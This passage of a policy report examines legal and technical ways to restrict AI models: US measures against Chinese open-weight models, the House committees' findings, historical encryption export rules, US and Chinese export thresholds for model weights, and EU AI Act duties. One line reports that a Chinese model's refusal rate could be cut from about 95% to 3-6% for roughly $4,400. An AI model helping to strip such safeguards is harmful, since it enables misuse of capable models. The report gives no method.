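Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other ways to reproduce a model. One is to obtain the techniques and design knowledge behind it, the subject of RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the original's outputs. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

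Both routes take more work than copying a file. A rival with the know-how still has to pay for training, and a distilled model may be weaker than its teacher. Good security therefore gives a ban time to have some effect, about a week in LLaMA's case.

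## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI deliberately publish their models' weights, whereas LLaMA and Miqu spread after someone broke their developers' rules. American companies build products on the Chinese models. Officials and members of Congress have discussed banning these models since early 2025, but by early December 2026 the federal government had restricted them only in its own systems and purchasing.

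### From DeepSeek's R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It was free to download and performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. By February 11, three states had barred DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The House Select Committee on China investigated the company that year. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar calls DeepSeek a tool for the Chinese Communist Party to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls" on advanced chips.

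Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 renewed the debate. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that the administration was again considering a ban over cybersecurity concerns. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer rated the model's ability as comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier, but anyone could download the Zhipu model.

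The administration still held back from restricting Chinese models. Reuters (2026), in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes officials looking for ways to discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger American industry or Beijing, and while keeping to a general policy against regulating AI. Two practical problems also weighed against a ban: many companies already depended on the models, and nobody had shown how to enforce a ban on files that people can copy.

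### Government devices and purchasing

Bans limited to government systems raise the fewest legal problems, because a government deciding what runs on its own computers acts much like any other customer. Virginia's governor issued an executive order banning DeepSeek on state employees' devices, on state equipment used by contractors, and on state-run wireless networks. The order does not restrict private use at home.

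The main federal measure is an order by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act set up a council that reviews suspect suppliers and recommends action. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

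Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It is dated July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it until October 20. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, and if that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before publication.

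Most of DHS's reasons concern hosted access: DeepSeek's servers are in China, creating an account reveals personal information, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems. These reasons don't apply to a copy of the weights running on a server in the United States, for which DHS relied on a vaguer warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

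The order's biggest gap is that it names only DeepSeek. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The order does not restrict that use, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Agencies may also struggle to find everything the order covers. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. An earlier order under the same act, against the software company Acronis, left contractors unsure what counted as prohibited "use", according to the National Law Review. A contractor might reasonably ask whether using a DeepSeek model in its marketing department counts.

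The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, added a contract clause on language models, effective October 19. Contractors must pass many of its terms on to subcontractors, but the terms about origin and foreign control are exempt for fully open models and openly licensed components, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause defines open-weight models separately from fully open ones, so a supplier using Qwen, Alibaba's model family, would have to work out whether the exemption covers Qwen.

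Bills in Congress would go further. S. 765 would bar executive agencies from using the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers could argue that it was using neither. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would instead keep all foreign adversaries' models, including Alibaba's, out of federal systems.

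### The Entity List and sanctions

Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a license. The listing can make it harder for Zhipu to obtain American chips for its next model, but it does not stop an American business from downloading and using the current one, because the business sends nothing to Zhipu by doing so.

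Treasury sanctions could reach further, because they can bar Americans from dealing with a company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is also meant to punish such companies, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*.

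Sanctions work by cutting commercial ties, but a company that uses free weights may have no such ties to the developer. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Their lawyers might still advise them to drop a sanctioned developer's model. The legal position would be clearer if more developers adopted licenses that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as some already have, because sanctions could forbid the resulting commercial relationship.

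### Liability for firms that host the models

Airbnb runs its Qwen models through service providers based in the United States. A law could penalize those providers without mentioning Airbnb. Congress penalized service providers in its TikTok law, but that law would probably not cover an American host running Alibaba's weights, so Congress would need a new statute.

In the meantime, the Commerce Department might be able to act under a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit transactions in information technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It threatened penalties for sellers but not for customers who kept using the software.

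Kaspersky was still selling its software and sending updates, so Commerce had ongoing business to stop. But a Chinese developer may have no further role once an American host has downloaded its weights. The host could also argue that published weights are "informational materials", which the law behind the 2019 order partly protects. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about Claude, but no court ruled on it.

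### Warnings and forced disclosure

Security agencies can warn the public without any new law. In a September 2026 advisory, for example, US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of distilling American models. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But warnings aren't binding, and a company that chose Moonshot's Kimi for its price may not care how Moonshot trained it.

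Reuters reported on November 18 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters describes the aim as "name and shame". Neither office commented, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, so its legal basis remains unknown. Companies might challenge such a rule as compelled speech, although American courts accept many requirements to publish plain facts.

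The plan's main weakness is that a company can disclose only what it knows. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 came from Kimi after users found traces of Kimi. Before then, a bank whose programmers used Cursor could have truthfully said it knew of no Chinese models in its business.

### The House investigation

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the results of a seven-month investigation. It is the fullest public account of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They reviewed the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and consulted frontier developers, security executives and researchers.

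The committees describe the three company case studies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose firms already known or suspected to use Chinese models, so the cases show how firms use these models but cannot be used to estimate how common that use is.

Each company used the models differently:

- **Airbnb** used customized Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handled about 80,000 interactions a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another model summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
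- **DoorDash** had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in ways it called "non-trivial", meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere** built its flagship model on Kimi.

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". That may also be true, since 80,000 interactions could be a small part of its AI use.

For the wider economy, the committees had to rely on indirect measures. They report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. That figure does not isolate American users, and downloads are a poor measure of use because one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Reuters adds that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were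 Chinese. OpenRouter counts tokens processed, which is closer to actual use, but it covers only traffic through its own service.

The committees' first finding is that use is widespread but hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from. Anysphere did much the same, which is good evidence for this claim. Because use can be hidden this way, the committees could not have produced a reliable national figure for it even with more time.

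The committees' second finding concerns demand. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the independent ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models. The remaining findings concern distillation, Beijing's support for open publication as a way to make other countries dependent, and growing security risks. They report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects.

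In their foreword, the chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Swapping a model is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. The chairmen's argument that a model is harder to find is stronger, since a radio stays where it was installed.

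### What the committees propose instead of a ban

The committees make 12 recommendations. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and government contracts, with a few waivers, and out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. A general ban is not among the main recommendations. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests, but a power company could not use a Chinese model to control sensitive parts of the grid.

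For everyone else, the committees focus on identifying which models are in use. They want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. If Anysphere had supplied one with Composer 2, its customers would have known about Kimi from the start. Such a list depends on honest suppliers and good records, and most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model.

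The committees also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and to support American open-weight alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) raises the concern that American companies have to choose between expensive US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but companies have little reason to switch if these cost more or perform worse.

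### The dispute over a ban

Supporters of restrictions cite different risks. Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warns that widespread adoption gives Beijing leverage and can spread its ideology and security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It wants officials to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. Mahmood estimated the gap at about seven months in testimony to the Select Committee. The committees now argue that it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

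Companies that use the models care about price and control. They can customize a downloaded model and keep customer data on American servers, which addresses much of the privacy complaint against DeepSeek's app. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, as saying that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. His claim is too broad to fit Airbnb, which ran its models only through approved American providers, but those providers cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws.

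Uko reports that critics of a ban say it would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. Defenders of open publication have a similar concern, since researchers and small firms use published weights to test and adapt models without a large developer's permission. According to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, a congressional advisory commission found that openness helps China innovate near the frontier despite limited computing power. That finding can equally support restrictions on Chinese models or more open publication by American developers.

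The suspicion of protectionism has some basis. OpenAI and Anthropic sell more expensive products that compete with the Chinese models, and the committees consulted frontier developers during their investigation. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The danger can be real even if some supporters of a ban have a commercial motive, but that motive gives Congress a reason to ask for evidence from sources other than the companies that would gain customers.

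### Could a ban on downloadable weights be enforced?

Uko reports that downloadable weights could make an outright ban "nearly impossible to enforce". That is right for some users and wrong for others.

Most large firms would probably comply with a ban, because they have assets to lose, employees who might report a violation, and records that investigators can demand. DoorDash listed its Chinese models after the House committees asked it to in writing. Apple and Google removed TikTok as soon as they faced penalties, and a large company would have even less reason to risk prosecution over a replaceable customer-service model. The main problem would be concealed derivatives of banned models, since a firm may buy software without knowing that it contains one, and tests of a model's ancestry are not conclusive.

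**Cloud hosts.** A cloud provider that offers Qwen as a ready-made service knows which model it is running and could withdraw it within a day. But many companies rent bare servers and load their own model files. The provider can see how much computing these customers use, but it would have to inspect their private data to learn which model is running. A ban could therefore quickly remove models from public catalogs but miss much private use. Download sites such as Hugging Face could remove the developers' official pages but would struggle to find every renamed or compressed copy, and foreign sites could keep offering the originals.

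The claim is mostly right for individuals. Someone can download a small model from a foreign site and run it on a laptop with no internet connection, and the police could discover this only by searching the laptop. But a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so many users of the largest models would have to rent servers from a cloud host.

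A ban on individuals using these models would also be harder to defend in court than the TikTok law. That law survived because of TikTok's data collection, but a model on someone's laptop can run without sending anything to China. The government would have to justify the ban by what the model can do or write, and a ban based on what it writes comes close to regulating speech.

A ban could thus remove Chinese models from most commercial products in the United States while leaving the weights in circulation. That might be enough to prevent economic dependence, but it would do much less against hackers. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban could have hindered that attack only if the attacker had relied on an American host.

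## Export lists with technical thresholds: encryption and model weights

Export lists restrict what can leave a country, whereas a US ban on Chinese models would restrict what Americans can use. Officials often write these lists in technical terms so that a company can measure its product and tell whether it needs a license. The United States controlled encryption software this way in the 1990s and tried the same with model weights in January 2025. China published a draft list for AI in October 2026.

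### Key length as a threshold

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and an attacker with no better method can try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, 65,536 times as many.

Until the end of 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced the licensing decisions. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to nearly everyone else.

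Computers kept getting faster while the threshold in the rule stayed the same. Cryptographers demonstrated the effect through public contests to find the key to an encrypted message. The security company RSA ran most of these contests and paid prizes.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher, with about 120 workstations | 8 days |
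| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | A larger volunteer network | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, with a machine that cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |
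| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The teams attacked several ciphers and some were luckier than others, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the trend is clear. In the last contest the computers tried about 245 billion keys a second, fast enough to go through every 40-bit key in under five seconds.

The government relaxed its export limits on encryption too late each time. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export list and allowed 56-bit products for two years if the seller promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Volunteers broke a 56-bit key less than six months later. In September 1998 the White House announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, two months after a private group had shown that it could break a 56-bit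 key in a weekend.

Exporters could freely sell only encryption below the threshold, so their foreign customers became less safe as computers got faster. In January 1996, seven prominent cryptographers had already recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for new systems that had to last 20 years. Foreign companies sold stronger products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers.

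The NSA still benefited from the rule, because most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser. But the weak settings remained available long after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted "export-grade" keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers, including ones in the United States, into using them.

### PGP and the printed book

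Regulators set the key-length threshold on the assumption that encryption would leave the country as a product with a seller. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Friends posted it online in June 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Later versions used 128-bit keys. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case without charges in January 1996, by which time people all over the world had the program.

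The export rules did not restrict books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. It required a license for a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later, PGP's makers printed a new version in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a working program without breaking US law.

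The Commerce Department knew about this gap. In its December 1996 rules, it expressly exempted printed source code but noted that it might later restrict text designed for scanning. It never did, probably because a license requirement for books would have been very hard to defend in court.

The same trick would not work for a modern AI model. Heron, the invented model from the opening section, has 70 billion weights. At four bits each, every weight would take one printed character, and at 5,000 characters a page the model would fill 14 million pages. Printing would also be unnecessary, because the US rule on model weights exempted publication in any form.

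### Bernstein, Junger and the relaxation of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did when someone ran it. Bernstein argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint on speech, because programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before speaking.

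A federal judge agreed with him in three rulings between 1996 and 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the last of them by two votes to one. The majority objected to the licensing system because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought national security required it, they had no firm deadline, and the applicant could not ask a court to review the refusal. The judges limited their decision to source code and left open whether object code, the version that computers run, was also speech.

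That decision is no longer a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Commerce changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. It ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing a program but needed a license to post the same program online. He lost in district court in 1998, when the judge found that encryption code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

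The Sixth Circuit's ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The victory was limited, because the court also said that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation meets intermediate scrutiny, the standard that the Supreme Court later applied in the TikTok case. Commerce had relaxed its rules three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the old controls were constitutional.

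Neither case clearly protects model weights. Researchers share and study weights, which supports a comparison with Junger's musical score. But nobody writes weights to explain an idea or learns much by reading them. A training program produces them, and they are more like the object code that the Ninth Circuit panel did not rule on. A developer would probably have a better argument against the licensing process. If officials could block publication indefinitely without giving reasons or facing court review, the panel's criticism would apply, though it would not be binding law.

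The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell consumer encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after emailing the government a copy or its web address. That notice requirement ended in 2021 for standard encryption methods. Software companies had lobbied for the 2000 rules, foreign competitors were gaining customers, and Congress was considering bills that would have gone further. The Bernstein ruling added to the pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

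### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that later wrote to Anthropic about its two Claude models, added model weights to the export list in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned advanced chips but also created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same computing threshold in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government.

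A company needed a license to send such weights to any other country. BIS planned to judge each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted. An exception eased transfers to companies from 18 close allies. The bureau focused on weights because developers often publish a model's design, or a competitor can work it out, whereas training new weights takes large clusters of advanced chips.

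The rule also applied to some models trained outside the United States. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a new "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Under such rules, an item made abroad with controlled American technology needs a US license as if it came from the United States. Developers therefore could not easily have avoided the control by training a large model in Singapore on American chips.

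BIS also warned cloud companies that a foreign company's American subsidiary could rent servers in the United States, train a model above the threshold and send the weights to its parent. The cloud company would export nothing itself, but BIS listed such a training job as a "red flag" that should prompt the cloud company to check the customer's plans.

Published weights were exempt because the export regulations do not cover most technology that anyone can freely obtain. A developer would not have needed a license to post online a model trained with 10^27 operations, but would have needed one to send the same weights privately to a company in Brazil.

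BIS also tried to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations still needed no license if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. This exemption meant that any developer who published a strong model could free weaker American models from control. By November 2026 that developer would probably have been Chinese, since six Chinese open-weight models then ranked above the best American one.

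Someone would have had to decide which of two models was more powerful. This is harder than counting operations, because one model may write better code while the other answers biology questions more accurately. A company that chose the wrong benchmark risked exporting without a required license.

BIS did not want to control every private version of a published model, so a company could freely export a version it had only lightly retrained. The control applied once the company had added a substantial amount of its own training. The European Commission later took a similar approach, setting its threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

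The entry was never tested in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the whole rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes this as a move from broad licensing toward controls aimed at particular risks, especially those involving China. The industry and several US partners had protested the rule, mostly over its chip limits.

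Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally delete the entry for model weights until November 19, 2026. The entry was therefore still on the export list, though BIS had told its staff not to enforce it, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter in June 2026. Enforcing the entry would have restricted where Anthropic could send the weights but not who could use the models over the internet.

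### Remote use of chips and models

This gap was partly deliberate. BIS wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve approved foreign customers well, so it expected them to sell hosted access there. The gap also followed from the bureau's long-standing advice that using software remotely is not an export. BIS took the same view of rented computing power in 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia.

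The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close this gap. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exporting an item or transferring it within a foreign country. Supporters were mostly concerned with rented chips, but the bill refers to controlled "items", which can include software and technology. If the bill became law and BIS put a model on its list, BIS could require a license for foreign use of that model without having to argue that answering a prompt is an export.

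In November 2026 BIS dealt with rented chips under its existing powers. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS attached the condition to the sale of the chip, which is clearly an export, and to later transfers of the chip abroad, so it avoided calling remote use an export.

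This rule has its own technical threshold, a total processing performance of 12 million. The figure for one chip is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. A data center would reach the threshold by giving Chinese customers access to about 760 H100s. Newer chips have higher figures, so fewer chips will fit under the threshold with each generation unless BIS raises it.

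BIS counts linked data centers that function as one together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the work among them. BIS gave data centers that already serve such customers above the limit 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements open to challenge.

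BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule can slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a large model on rented American chips. It does not limit which hosted models foreigners may use or what those models can do. A Chinese programmer with an account at an American AI company also uses American chips, but the rule covers large-scale computing for particular companies, not individual chatbot questions.

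### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern medicine and solar power. Exporters may not sell prohibited technologies abroad and need a license for restricted ones.

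According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", regardless of model size (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A small model trained on sensitive records could therefore need a license even if it ranked far below the top ten.

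The ministries propose capability thresholds for agents. One restriction covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Another covers systems that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. Whether an agent meets these thresholds depends heavily on the test. The same agent might complete 95% of the steps in a simple travel booking but 60% in a difficult programming task.

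Some entries describe uses instead of scores. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find security flaws. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, presents the revision as routine for a country that used to import most of its technology and now exports much of it.

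荣 points to a more specific cause, the Chinese-developed agent Manus. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December it agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. Exporters now have to register before transferring listed technology abroad. The events that trigger registration closely match the Manus case and include selling intellectual property to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign company take control of the company that owns it.

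Foreign users would notice much less. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts, but access through an app, a website or a programming interface does not, and neither does a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device. A developer could get a license almost automatically to put its model on its own foreign cloud, but might face a full review to install an unpublished model in a foreign bank's data center.

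Officials had earlier considered a stricter approach. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would have hurt the companies' growing foreign business, which the October draft leaves mostly unrestricted.

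The list excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 applies this exemption to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights, but only ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt, because it has no published version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which is below the size threshold, but it would be covered as one of the world's top ten models if DeepSeek had not already published it.

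Publishing a new restricted model would still require a license, though the ministry promises to approve applications more or less automatically. Stan reports, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week and obtained the right to publish and license their technology abroad. That suggests the government does not want to stop open publication for now. But it learns about a release beforehand, and officials could change the "automatic" approval policy without rewriting the technical thresholds.

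### Comparing the lists

| List | Technical line | Published material | Hosted access from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption rules, 1990s | Keys of 40 bits, later 56 | Books exempt, online source code restricted until 2000 | Not an important case, since users ran the software themselves |
| US weights entry, 2025 | 10^26 operations, adjusted for the best open-weight model | Exempt | Not covered |
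| China's draft, 2026 | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten rank | Exempt once public, with easy licenses for new releases | Exempt |

Key length was the easiest of these thresholds to apply, because anyone could count the bits. It became outdated as attackers got faster and could break longer keys. A threshold of 10^26 operations can become outdated in two ways, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it and better training methods let developers reach the same ability below it. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations in one year and developers halve the requirement every year. Two years later it takes 5 × 10^25, so a new model with that skill needs no license.

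BIS's adjustment for open-weight models dealt only with the first of these problems. China's ranking rule deals with both, since ten models are always in the top ten, however they were trained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why a size limit alone would not be enough. The ranking rule's disadvantage is that a developer can count operations before training but cannot know how its model will rank, and an unchanged model could stop needing a license because a competitor released something better.

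The AI lists restrict sharing a model with one foreign customer more strictly than publishing it for everyone. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect commercial secrets, which companies have their own reasons not to publish, but it makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, who can download a published model. After Bernstein and Junger, the American government had a legal reason to be careful about restricting publication. China has no comparable court rulings, so its exemption looks more like a choice to support its open-weight developers.

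Neither AI list covers ordinary hosted access, which is how most people use the strongest closed models. China left it out to protect its companies' sales abroad. In the United States, the November 2026 rule removed the only list entry for weights and added none for models. Unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or BIS writes a new rule, an official who wants to stop foreigners using an American model over the internet would probably have to send another letter like Lutnick's. The official would then have to defend the same disputed claim that using a model is an export.

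## Laws and bills that set a threshold for release

Export lists do not stop a developer from releasing a model at home. The European Union, several US states and members of Congress have written rules for domestic release, most of which apply to models above a compute threshold. As of early December 2026, only the EU among them had a law that let an authority take such a model off the market.

### From notification to recall in the EU

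The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Heron, the invented model with 70 billion weights, stayed below that threshold with 15 trillion training tokens. Training it on 25 trillion would have taken about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, and the presumption would apply.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. In the notice, the provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as having "systemic risk".

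The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results and autonomy, and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The Commission could use this power to designate distilled models that fall far below the compute threshold. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

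A provider of a systemic-risk model does not need permission to release it, but has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with these duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

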